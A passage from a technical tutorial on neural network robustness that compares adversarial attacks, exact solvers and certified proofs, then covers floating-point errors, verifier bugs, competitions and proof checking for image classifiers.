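$$m = 1 - h_1 - h_2, \qquad h_1 = \max(x_1+x_2,\,0), \qquad h_2 = \max(x_1-x_2,\,0).$$

These are the two units that illustrated the convex barrier. At the origin both output 0, so the margin is 1. If each input can move by up to ε, the outputs add up to $2x_1$ where both units are on, and to $x_1+x_2$ or $x_1-x_2$ where only one is on. Each of these sums is at most 2ε, so the lowest margin is $1-2\varepsilon$ and the robust radius in ℓ∞ is exactly 0.5.

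Most proof methods certify a smaller radius, because they allow the two outputs to add up to more than they really can:

| Method | Upper bound on $h_1+h_2$ | Radius proved |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4ε | 0.25 |
| Triangle relaxation | 3ε | 0.33 |
| Triangle relaxation, one unit split | 3ε | 0.33 |
| Both units split | 2ε | 0.5 |

Each unit's input $z$ lies between −2ε and 2ε. Interval arithmetic allows both units to output 2ε at once, although no input makes them do so. The triangle limits each output to $(z+2\varepsilon)/2$, and the two limits add up to $x_1+2\varepsilon$, which is at most 3ε. Splitting on one unit leaves this bound at 3ε, because at the input (ε, ε) the first unit outputs 2ε and the triangle still allows the second to output ε, although its actual output is 0. The bound becomes exact only when both units are split. Multiplying Lipschitz constants gives the same 4ε bound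 on the fall in the margin as interval arithmetic, because each layer has a constant of 2 in ℓ∞.

Attacks can also fail on this network. At ε = 0.6, the input (0.6, 0) is an adversarial example, since both units output 0.6 and the margin is −0.2. But at the origin both ReLUs receive an input of 0, where their derivative is undefined. If the software sets it to 0, the gradient is zero and an attack that starts at the origin never moves. A random start usually solves this, failing only where $x_1 < -|x_2|$, because both units are off there and the gradient is again zero. That region is a quarter of the allowed square, so one random start in four gets stuck. With five independent starts, all five get stuck about once in a thousand runs. In a real network, nobody knows what share of starting points would get stuck.

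At ε = 0.4, the true minimum margin is 0.2, so an attack cannot find an adversarial example. The triangle relaxation cannot prove that none exists, because its lower bound on the margin is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Someone with only these two tools would have to leave the input undecided.

A heuristic score can stay the same when robustness changes greatly. Multiplying the two output weights by ten gives the margin $1 - 10h_1 - 10h_2$ and reduces the robust radius from 0.5 to 0.05. With the derivative convention above, a gradient penalty evaluated at the origin is zero for both networks. The proved radii do shrink in proportion, to 0.025 with intervals and 0.033 with triangles.

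### How far do attacks overshoot?

A minimum-distance attack gives only an upper bound on the robust radius. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how loose that bound is on an MNIST network with about 20,000 weights, 24 units in each hidden layer and 97% accuracy. They took ten images and tried to turn each into each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 problems. For each problem they did the following:

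1. Run the Carlini–Wagner attack. Its result is an upper limit on the distance, and the lower limit is 0.
2. Ask the exact solver Reluplex whether an adversarial example exists at some distance between the two limits.
3. If it does, lower the upper limit. If it does not, raise the lower limit.
4. Stop when the two limits are within 0.001 of each other.

In ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 problems. On those, the average distance was 0.042 for the adversarial examples the attack found and 0.038 for the nearest ones that exist. Averaged problem by problem, the nearest example was about 12% closer than the attack's, but in many cases it was 30% or 40% closer.

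Those large errors came from local minima. When the researchers moved the starting point slightly towards the true nearest example, gradient descent found it, but random steps hardly helped. The errors were also concentrated in particular images. On an adversarially trained version of the network, the true nearest examples for one picture of a 9 were 21% to 47% closer than those the attack found, depending on the target digit. Running more attacks of the same kind on such an image is therefore unlikely to reveal the error.

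Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained nine networks for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, each with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and used 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 test images. On each image they ran seven attacks, kept the nearest adversarial example that any of them found, and computed the true minimum distance with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer solver. This took about 45,000 processor-core hours. They published the adversarial examples as a data set called UG100, so anyone can compare a new attack with the true minimum.

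The table shows how much larger the distance found by each attack was than the true ℓ∞ distance, on average.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest result of all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| DeepFool, which steps towards a linear approximation of the boundary | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel–Bethge, which follows the boundary towards the image | 18.5% | 509% |
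| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |

Different attacks come closest on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Combining attacks helps because they fail on different images. Brendel–Bethge is very unreliable on CIFAR-10, yet leaving it out of the MNIST group raises the overshoot above the true distance from 4.1% to 6.8%. More computation helped much less than variety. With faster settings, the same seven attacks took about eight hours on one desktop-class machine and overshot by 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10. Random noise needed about five times the true distance on MNIST and thirteen times on CIFAR-10, which fits the earlier evidence that noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples.

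These averages exclude the cases that were hardest for the solver. Marro and Lombardi left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases for which MIPVerify failed to establish the exact distance. For one CIFAR-10 network, it established the distance in only 56% of cases. Attacks may do worse on the excluded images, but we can't tell from these data. The networks are also tiny by current standards, with one or two hidden layers, and the best of them classified only 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

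The overshoot was regular enough to correct for. Marro and Lombardi fitted a line that converts the attack's distance into a cautious estimate, meant to exceed the true distance in only 1% of cases. On held-out images, the estimate was too high in 0.9% to 1.3% of cases for every combination of network and attack settings except one, where the rate was 4.1%. But fitting the line requires true distances for the same network, so nobody can fit it for a network too large for an exact solver.

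### Did adversarial training really help?

Carlini, Katz and colleagues also used exact distances to test whether adversarial training with PGD makes a network more robust or only makes its adversarial examples harder to find. Reluplex finished 35 problems on both the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one:

| Average ℓ∞ distance on the 35 problems | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
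|---|---|---|---|
| According to the attack | 0.042 | 0.180 | 4.3 |
| True minimum | 0.039 | 0.165 | 4.2 |

The improvement was real. The attack overestimated the distances on both networks by about the same proportion, so the ratio between them was almost correct.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the problems the solver finished were not a random sample. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the 38 problems that Reluplex finished but 0.063 for all 90, so the finished problems tended to be the more fragile ones. Measured by the attack alone, adversarial training raised the average distance over all 90 problems from 0.063 to 0.219, a factor of 3.5 rather than 4.2.

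Adversarial training also made the network less robust in 7 of the 35 problems, where the true distance to the nearest adversarial example shrank by 13% on average. A heuristic can therefore make a network more robust on average but less robust at a particular input, and only a check at that input can reveal this.

UG100 contains a small bias in favour of adversarial training. For all six architectures, the group of attacks overshot more on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. The difference was largest for an MNIST network, where the overshoot rose from 4.5% to 8.8%. Attacks therefore make adversarially trained networks look a few per cent more robust than they are, which is small compared with a threefold or fourfold increase in distance.

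Earlier forms of training on adversarial examples did much less well. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) compared two attacks on LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST. One was the method of Szegedy and colleagues. The other kept every ReLU in the state it had at the original image, so that a linear program could find the nearest adversarial example under that restriction. The researchers added the adversarial examples from one attack to the training set, trained the network further, and repeated this once. The table shows the share of test images for which each attack found an adversarial example within 20 grey levels.

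| Network | Szegedy and colleagues' attack | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Trained further on Szegedy and colleagues' attack | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Trained further on the linear program | 1.12% | 5.03% |

The second network had a quarter fewer vulnerable images than the original when measured with the attack used in training, but only 2.5% fewer when measured with the linear program. It had mostly become resistant to that one attack. A single step of the fast gradient sign method would have been even more misleading, since it found an adversarial example for just one of the 10,000 test images on the original network.

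Bastani and colleagues conclude that their own training avoids this problem, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They also measured the fall from 7.15% to 5.03%, about 30%, with the attack used in training. With the other attack, the fall is 15%. The linear program's distances are upper bounds, like those of any attack, because the nearest adversarial example may lie where some unit has changed state and because the program tries only the class with the second-highest score.

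The contrast with PGD training probably comes from the timing of the adversarial examples. Bastani and colleagues generated examples once per round and kept them, so the network could learn to classify those particular images, whereas PGD training generates new ones at every step. Carlini, Katz and colleagues found no sign that PGD training had fitted the network to one attack, although their evidence covers only ten images.

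### How many images does the attack miss, and how many does the proof?

A small error in distance can still cause a large error in accuracy. If an attack overshoots by 10%, then at ε = 0.4 it misses every image whose true radius lies between about 0.36 and 0.4. The error in attacked accuracy depends on how many images fall in that range.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) counted the missed images directly in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* by running PGD and their exact solver on the same networks and test sets. They also compared the results with the best earlier proofs for each network. The table gives the true robust accuracy where the solver decided every image, and a range where it ran out of time on some. The last two columns are differences in percentage points.

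| Network | ε | Attacked accuracy | True robust accuracy | Earlier certified accuracy | Missed by attack | Missed by proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training, 400 units | 0.1 | 91.0% | 90.3% | 84.6% | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| MNIST, certified training, 4,804 units | 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Same design, trained for larger ε | 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 82.5% | 1.1 | 6.8 |
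| Same design | 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% | 65.0% | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| Same design | 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% | 37.5% | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, certified training, 48,064 units | 0.3 | 80.3% | 75.8–75.9% | 58.0% | 4.4–4.5 | 17.8–17.9 |
| CIFAR-10, certified training, 6,244 units | 2/255 | 51.8% | 49.8–50.2% | 46.4% | 1.6–2.0 | 3.4–3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, certified training, 107,496 units | 8/255 | 23.5% | 22.4–22.7% | 21.5% | 0.8–1.1 | 0.9–1.2 |

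In every row but the last, the proof missed clearly more images than the attack did, so attacked accuracy was the better estimate of true robust accuracy. This holds even though the certified training in the table minimised the same kind of bound that the earlier proofs used. The newer AutoAttack would probably miss fewer images than plain PGD, and current verifiers are much tighter than the earlier proofs.

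Differences in accuracy can also understate how often an attack fails, because most images are either robust or misclassified from the start. At ε = 0.1, 2.5% of the test images were correctly classified by the 4,804-unit network but vulnerable to attack, and PGD failed to find an adversarial example for about a tenth of these. At ε = 0.4, the share for the corresponding network was 22.9%, and PGD missed 43% of them.

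Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD almost always succeeds when the nearest adversarial example is very close, and fails much more often when its distance approaches ε. They explain this by noting that a single run succeeds only if its starting point leads the search to an adversarial example. In the hand-worked network at ε = 0.6, three quarters of starting points do. When the nearest example lies only just within ε, few may do so. The researchers point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just within ε, which would make it look robust under PGD while it remained vulnerable.

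An attack can miss so many adversarial examples that the less robust of two networks appears more robust. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) concerns networks whose internal values are limited to two levels, which makes gradients a poor guide for attacks. Training with larger perturbations raised the share of images proved robust at the smallest test ε, but lowered accuracy under PGD at the same ε. The verifier is exact, so the proved share is close to the true share unless the verifier times out on many images.

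Proofs can be much looser on networks that were not trained for robustness. Tjeng and colleagues tested two small MNIST networks of this kind, with 20 units per layer, and averaged the distances over 100 images. The best lower bound in ℓ∞ was less than half the true minimum, so a network robust at 0.1 would be certified only to about 0.05. The interval proof for the hand-worked network is also loose by a factor of two.

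### Loose proofs and lost robustness

Exact solvers cannot determine the true robust accuracy of larger networks, and the certified accuracy can depend almost entirely on the proof method. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) reports on a PGD-trained residual network with 311,000 units, tested at ε = 1/500, or about half a grey level. A verifier based on CROWN-IBP proved none of the 768 images selected for testing robust. GPUPoly, a tighter verifier that follows linear bounds back through the layers, proved 651 of them robust, or 85%. Its median time per image was 11.7 seconds, compared with 5.3 for the first verifier. The first verifier's result of zero was therefore mainly due to its loose bounds.

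At 8/255, which is about sixteen times larger, bounds on such networks usually prove very little. Researchers therefore train a different network for which proofs work, and this changes the robustness as well as the proof. Let A be a network with high attacked accuracy and B a network built for proof. Write $a$ for attacked accuracy, $t$ for true robust accuracy and $c$ for certified accuracy. The gap between the two published figures is then

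$$a_A - c_B = \underbrace{(a_A - t_A)}_{\text{missed by the attack on A}} + \underbrace{(t_A - t_B)}_{\text{robustness lost}} + \underbrace{(t_B - c_B)}_{\text{loose proof on B}}.$$

An exact solver can measure how loose the proof is. Attacking B at least bounds the looseness, because $t_B$ cannot exceed $a_B$. The robustness lost is harder to measure because it depends on $t_A$. An attack gives an upper bound on $t_A$, but a useful lower bound requires a proof, and proofs fail on A.

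Two of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested are small enough for all the terms to have useful limits. Both networks share a 4,804-unit design and were tested at ε = 0.1. Network A had adversarial training, and network B had certified training.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked accuracy (PGD) | True robust accuracy | Earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, adversarial training | 99.0% | 95.9% | 92.8–95.8% | – |
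| B, certified training | 98.1% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |

The published gap, A's attacked accuracy minus B's earlier certified accuracy, is 1.7 points. The looseness of the earlier proof on B accounts for 1.4 of them. A's true robust accuracy is at most 95.8%, so certified training lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points and may have raised it by up to 2.8. On this easy task, the main drawback of making the network provable was a loss of about one point of ordinary accuracy.

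The results are very different on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The adversarially trained network that withstood the 2018 attacks kept 47% accuracy at almost the same ε. The 107,496-unit network in the earlier table, built for proof at around the same time, has a certified accuracy of 22.4% with the exact solver, which is 24.6 points lower. The solver found adversarial examples or ordinary errors on all but 22.7% of the images, so a perfect verifier would narrow this gap by at most 0.3 points.

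The other 24.3 points are some mixture of missed adversarial examples on A and lost robustness, probably mostly lost robustness. Even if attacks had missed ten points on A, about as many as in the worst row of the earlier table, 14 points would remain. This estimate extrapolates from small networks to a large one and can't replace a measurement. The two networks also differ in size and design, so we can't attribute the whole loss to requiring provability. B clearly loses a great deal of accuracy, since it classifies only 27% of unperturbed images correctly.

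Current networks show the same pattern, with higher attacked and certified accuracies. The leaderboard record at 8/255 is an attacked accuracy of 75.3%, and SortNet's certified accuracy is about 40%, a gap of about 35 points. SortNet classifies about 55% of unperturbed images correctly, and its true robust accuracy cannot be higher than that, so loose proofs can explain at most about 15 points of the gap. At least 20 points must come from adversarial examples that attacks missed on the record network or from SortNet being less robust. SortNet may be less robust partly because the record network is larger and was trained on more data. Tighter proofs can matter more at smaller radii, as the exact checks on Gowal and colleagues' interval-trained networks showed.

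A network can sometimes be made easier to prove things about without losing much robustness. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest weights of an MNIST network with 500 ReLU units to zero, without retraining it. They removed between 50% and 90% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second.

| First-layer weights removed | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Upper bound on true robust accuracy |
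|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 69.2% | 85.6% |
| 50% | 95.8% | 74.8% | 85.4% |
| 80% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 85.0% |
| 90% | 95.1% | 81.2% | 82.0% |

Removing 80% of the first-layer weights raised certified accuracy by 12.5 points, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed and the upper bound on robustness fell by 0.7 points. The share of undecided images shrank from 16.5% to 3.2%, mainly because the solver ran out of time on fewer of them. With 90% of those weights removed, almost no images were left undecided, but both certified accuracy and its upper bound had fallen, which suggests that the network had become less robust.

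## What can still go wrong when a proof exists?

The certified accuracies in these comparisons are lower bounds only if the proofs hold for the network as it runs on a computer. A proof usually treats the network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer rounds almost every result. The program that produced the proof may also contain a bug. Even a correct proof may cover too narrow a property to keep the system safe.

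### Rounding and the order of operations

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 has no effect. As a result,

$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad\text{but}\qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1.$$

In exact arithmetic, both are 1. On a computer, the result depends on the order of operations, and software libraries use different orders for speed. Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but they add up thousands of products, so two machines may give slightly different scores for the same image.

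These differences can change the label only if the margin is tiny. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how an attacker can find images with such a margin. They trained small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 2/255. The search had three steps:

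1. Take an image at which the verifier reports the network robust, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed perturbation with the lowest margin, which is now barely above zero.
3. Change small patches of the perturbed image at random by up to 0.0000002, staying within ε, and keep each change that lowers the margin in the software that runs the network.

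The first step works on any continuous network that is robust at some image and does not give every image the same label. As that image changes into one with a different label, its worst-case margin moves continuously from positive to negative, so it passes through every tiny positive value.

Jia and Rinard tested five ways of computing a convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs, on 32 MNIST images and 32 CIFAR-10 images. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the software misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out. The Winograd algorithm, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, failed on 7 of the MNIST images and 25 of the CIFAR-10 images. The other four each failed on 1 to 3 MNIST images and 6 to 16 CIFAR-10 images.

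The researchers chose these images to be borderline, so the result has little bearing on certified accuracies measured on ordinary test images, few of which should have such a small worst-case margin. The result matters more where an attacker can choose the input. Loose bounds also give some accidental protection. CROWN, whose bounds are loose, proved the MNIST network robust at 29 of the 32 original images but at none of the darkened ones.

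### Networks built to mislead a verifier

An attacker who supplies the network can do much more. Jia and Rinard built a network with two scores, a ReLU output $u$ and the constant 10⁻⁷. They set the weights so that the input to the ReLU has a maximum of exactly zero over the allowed region. CROWN proved that $u$ is always 0, so the constant is always the larger score. But rounding errors can lift $u$ above 10⁻⁷, and Jia and Rinard found inputs that changed the label in all five implementations. Requiring a larger margin would not prevent this, because the attacker can multiply both scores by ten million.

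In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding in an exact verifier's solver to build networks whose actual robustness was very different from what the verifier reported. They also showed how to hide a backdoor that the verifier missed. Adding a tiny random change to the weights stopped this attack, but the researchers expected others to be possible. Verifiers based on sound bound propagation avoid this weakness because they don't rely on such a solver.

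Even a verifier that makes no rounding errors can prove a property that the deployed network lacks. Suppose one unit computes $10^8 + 1 - 10^8$, and later layers swap two classes whenever the result is 0. In exact arithmetic the unit always outputs 1, so the verifier can correctly prove that the classes never swap. They do swap, but only on machines that perform the addition first and round the sum to $10^8$, which makes the unit output 0.

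Rounding errors can also invalidate the guarantees of randomized smoothing. The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of nearby images, but the computer rounds the sum of image and noise, and the last digits can be enough to identify which image a copy came from. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomised Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, constructed a case with an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8, inside the certified radius of 1.26. They also gave a sound version of the procedure that runs at essentially the same speed.

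### Can a verifier account for rounding?

Jia and Rinard point out that the error of an unsound verifier has no known limit, so there is still no guarantee even if one takes the easy precaution of verifying a slightly larger region than needed, for instance ε = 0.1 for a claim about 0.09999.

A verifier can instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its ranges always contain the true values. If it also accounts for rounding in the deployed network, the proof applies to that network, but only for the implementation it describes. Switching to a faster convolution or to 16-bit numbers can invalidate the guarantee. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that such verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Solving the problem in exact fractions would remove rounding errors from the verifier, but the network would then have to run in exact arithmetic too.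 Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered this.

Another solution is to restrict the values that the network's weights and activations can take. If they are all multiples of 1/16, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the accumulated rounding error stays below 1/512, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact value, so every machine gets the same answer. However, researchers know much less about training such coarse networks to be robust.

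### When machines disagree about a counterexample

Rounding also affected the 2025 verification competition, although nobody was attacking the tools. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once with an exact check and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. The organisers changed the rules again in 2026. The table shows how many answers they rejected in the regular track, either as wrong or for lack of a valid counterexample.

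| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tolerance raised the 2025 total of wrong answers from 62 to 495. Newly accepted counterexamples turned other tools' proofs into wrong answers, so each tool's count of wrong answers rose by as much as its count of proved properties fell. Most of the increase comes from SobolBox, which samples inputs and reports a property as proved if the range of outputs it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Without SobolBox, the total still rises from 7 to 58.

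Some of the 58 may not be mistakes. An input a millionth outside the limits can violate a property that holds everywhere within them, and a tool that proved the property would then be right. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to meet the limits exactly and ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the counterexample did not count against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that these rules make borderline verdicts reproducible but cannot define validity independently of the software.

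### Bugs that the competition cannot see

Some errors are ordinary programming mistakes. Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 contest, had 955 answers rejected, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that processed its counterexamples. The organisers noticed because they run every counterexample through the network.

Competitions between verification tools do not check proofs directly. A tool that reports a property as proved receives the points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A false proof, even one from the winner, can therefore go unnoticed if the counterexample is hard to find.

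Benchmarks with known answers can expose bugs in a verifier. For example, the designer of the competition's 3-SAT benchmark knows in advance which formulas have a solution. A verifier that "proves" robustness for a formula with a solution must have a bug. But each formula becomes a network with a single hidden layer, so the benchmark cannot expose bugs in the code for convolutions or transformers.

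*SoundnessBench* (2024) covers more kinds of networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Its 26 networks were trained to misclassify certain planted inputs but to be correct and robust at most others, so that attacks would not find the planted errors. They contain 206 hidden counterexamples in total. The benchmark exposed bugs in the established verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The competition now includes a version of the benchmark in which every property is false, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug.

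Testing a verifier has the same limitation as attacking a network. A false proof shows that the program is faulty, but finding none does not rule out bugs that the tests did not trigger. A verifier may also produce no false proofs because it runs out of time on every hard problem.

A developer can learn more from each test by checking the intermediate bounds as well as the final verdict. ACT, another competition entry, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the computed values lie within ACT's derived bounds. For example, if a hidden unit outputs 2.1 for an allowed input and the verifier's upper bound for that unit is 2.0, the bound is wrong, even if the final verdict is right.

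### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write down its proof for a separate program to check. The hand-worked network with the margin $1 - h_1 - h_2$ shows what such a proof looks like. At ε = 0.4 an adversarial example would need $h_1 + h_2 \ge 1$. The proof splits this into four cases:

| Units that are on | A counterexample needs | The limits on the input give |
|---|---|---|
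| Both | $2x_1 \ge 1$ | $2x_1 \le 0.8$ |
| Only the first | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ | $x_1 + x_2 \le 0.8$ |
| Only the second | $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$ | $x_1 - x_2 \le 0.8$ |
| Neither | $0 \ge 1$ | – |

Each row is a contradiction. For the first row, the proof only has to record the multiplier 2 for the limit $x_1 \le 0.4$. Farkas's lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker multiplies, adds and compares, and confirms that the cases cover every possibility. It doesn't have to repeat the verifier's search for splits and multipliers, so it can be a much shorter program than the verifier.

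Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added proof production to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases, with little added running time. But it relies on the simplex method, which the fastest verifiers don't use. For verifiers based on branch and bound, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) proposed a common proof format in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. The format records how the verifier split the problem into cases where neurons are on or off. Their checker handled a benchmark of 400 problems on 16 networks.

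Proofs can get very large, because every remaining case needs its own contradiction. A proof with a million cases and 10,000 eight-byte multipliers per case would take 80 gigabytes. The checker may also contain bugs or make rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues (2023) rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, a language that lets them prove properties of the code and calculate with exact fractions. Exact arithmetic is slower, since the numerators and denominators can grow with each operation.

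Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Even a checked proof applies only to the network in exact arithmetic unless it also accounts for rounding in the deployed software.

### Proving the certifier correct

For Lipschitz-bounded networks, the certificate is a short calculation, so one can prove the code correct instead of checking each result. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. They also found that earlier implementations could sometimes issue false certificates.

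One source of error is power iteration, which approaches a matrix's largest singular value from below. Stopping it early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. If the estimate for each of ten layers were 11% too low, the radius would be about three times too large. Engineers normally run enough iterations to make the error much smaller, but even a small underestimate invalidates the proof.

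A safe method approaches the largest singular value from above. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values can't be smaller than the largest one. For singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5, this gives a bound of 2.29. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose squares the singular values, so the largest one dominates the sum more. Applying the same formula to the product and taking the square root gives 2.03. Squaring the singular values again and taking the fourth root instead gives 2.001. Each number is a valid upper bound, so the program can stop at any point.

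This approach requires skilled work to write the specification and guide the prover, and the result applies only to networks with this kind of certificate. It also covers only the certifier, so rounding in the software that computes the scores can still cause errors.

### Did the verifier prove the intended property?

A verifier proves the property in its input file, which may differ from the one the engineer meant. If the file for a ten-class network omits one of the nine wrong classes, the verifier may correctly prove the property for the other eight while an adversarial example exists for the missing one.

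The file format used in the competition made such mistakes more likely. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of VNN-LIB had no precisely defined syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read the files, and the tools accepted slightly different inputs. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and standard programs for reading the files.

### A true certificate for a wrong answer

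Even if the arithmetic, the code and the file are all correct, a robustness certificate covers only one input, one norm and one radius. Many harmless changes fall outside that range. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by ten grey levels exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and the change has an ℓ2 norm of 2.17, fifteen times the radius of 36/255 used for the Lipschitz networks. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can turn white pixels black, which is a change of size 1 in ℓ∞.

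Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this in *Breaking Certified Defenses*. Their Shadow Attack does not limit the norm of the perturbation. It looks for one that a person would overlook, by maximising

$$L(F(x+\delta),\,y) \;-\; \lambda_1\, C(\delta) \;-\; \lambda_2\, TV(\delta) \;-\; \lambda_3\, D(\delta).$$

Here $C$ measures the overall change in colour, $TV$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation, and $D$ measures how differently the perturbation affects the red, green and blue channels. The constants λ weight each penalty. The resulting perturbation looks like a soft shadow across the picture.

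Against randomized smoothing, the attack looks for a change to the image that gives nearly all of many noisy copies the same wrong label, which makes the certified radius large. The attack produced mislabeled images whose certificates were often as strong as those of unaltered images, both against smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and against CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10.

The theorem still holds under this attack. Suppose the system certifies the original image as "cat" with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and the altered image as "dog" with the same radius. No image can lie within both radii, so the two images must be at least 1 apart, and the certificate for the original never covered the altered image. Both certificates are true, but the attack succeeds against anyone who treats a certificate as evidence that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the image.

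Certificates for test images also do not cover the images a system receives in use, and each of those needs its own certificate. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. At 100 seconds per picture, a verifier on one machine would need 125 days to process them, a delay that Lipschitz networks avoid.

### Properties that describe the world more directly

Several competition benchmarks replace norm limits with changes closer to physical ones. In one, a generative model distorts a handwritten digit as if someone had slanted it, and the verifier checks the generator and the classifier together. The proof covers every distortion the generator can produce from a given set of settings, but no other slanted digits, so its value depends on how well the generator imitates real handwriting.

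The MetaRoom benchmark covers small camera movements in indoor scenes. Its designers used three-dimensional scans to compute the range of values each pixel takes as the camera moves, and the verifier has to prove that the label stays the same for all images within those ranges. Ladner and colleagues give the examples of a 0.01 millimetre shift and a 0.00025 degree rotation. A real robot's camera moves much more than that, so the property, though physically meaningful, covers little of what happens in practice.

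A proof about a controller can cover a whole range of states, as with ACAS Xu. But proving that a vehicle stays stable also requires a model of how the vehicle moves. In one benchmark, that model is a small network trained to approximate a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone), so the proof applies to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

### What a limited certificate is still worth

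The usual reply to these objections is that a limited claim is still stronger than an untested one. A certificate at ε = 8/255 does not cover shadows, but it proves that no combination of pixel changes within that limit will alter the network's prediction, which no number of failed attacks can do. Its assumptions are also explicit, so an engineer can check each one. This is a convincing reason to certify a given network, since doing so does not make the network worse. It is a weaker reason to choose one network over another, because certifiable networks often make more mistakes on ordinary images.

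Attacks can test the assumptions that a proof leaves out. An engineer can attack certified inputs on the same software and hardware that the system will use. Any success within the certified radius reveals an error in the arithmetic, the verifier or the specification. A standard attack may be too weak to expose rounding errors, because they matter only where the margin is almost zero. Jia and Rinard's search reached such points by starting from the worst perturbation that the verifier had found and making random changes to it. In 18 of their 82 successful cases, the starting perturbation worked unchanged.

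## What is gained by combining the three?

Jia and Rinard combined two approaches in their search for rounding errors, starting their attack from a perturbation supplied by a verifier. Training methods more often start with an attack, which picks a point, and then use a bound to cover the region around it. The aim is to keep some of the accuracy of adversarial training and some of the provability of interval training.

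### Attacks and bounds in one training step

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev published in 2020, trains a network in stages, one per layer. In the stage for layer $k$, it does the following for each training image:

1. Compute a convex region that contains every output layer $k$ can produce for the allowed inputs.
2. Run projected gradient descent (PGD) inside that region to find the point with the highest loss in the rest of the network.
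3. Train the later layers on that point, while the layers up to $k$ stay fixed.

The point may not correspond to any real image, because the region also contains outputs the layer never produces. Training on the point is still useful, since a verifier that relies on the same region has to rule it out too.

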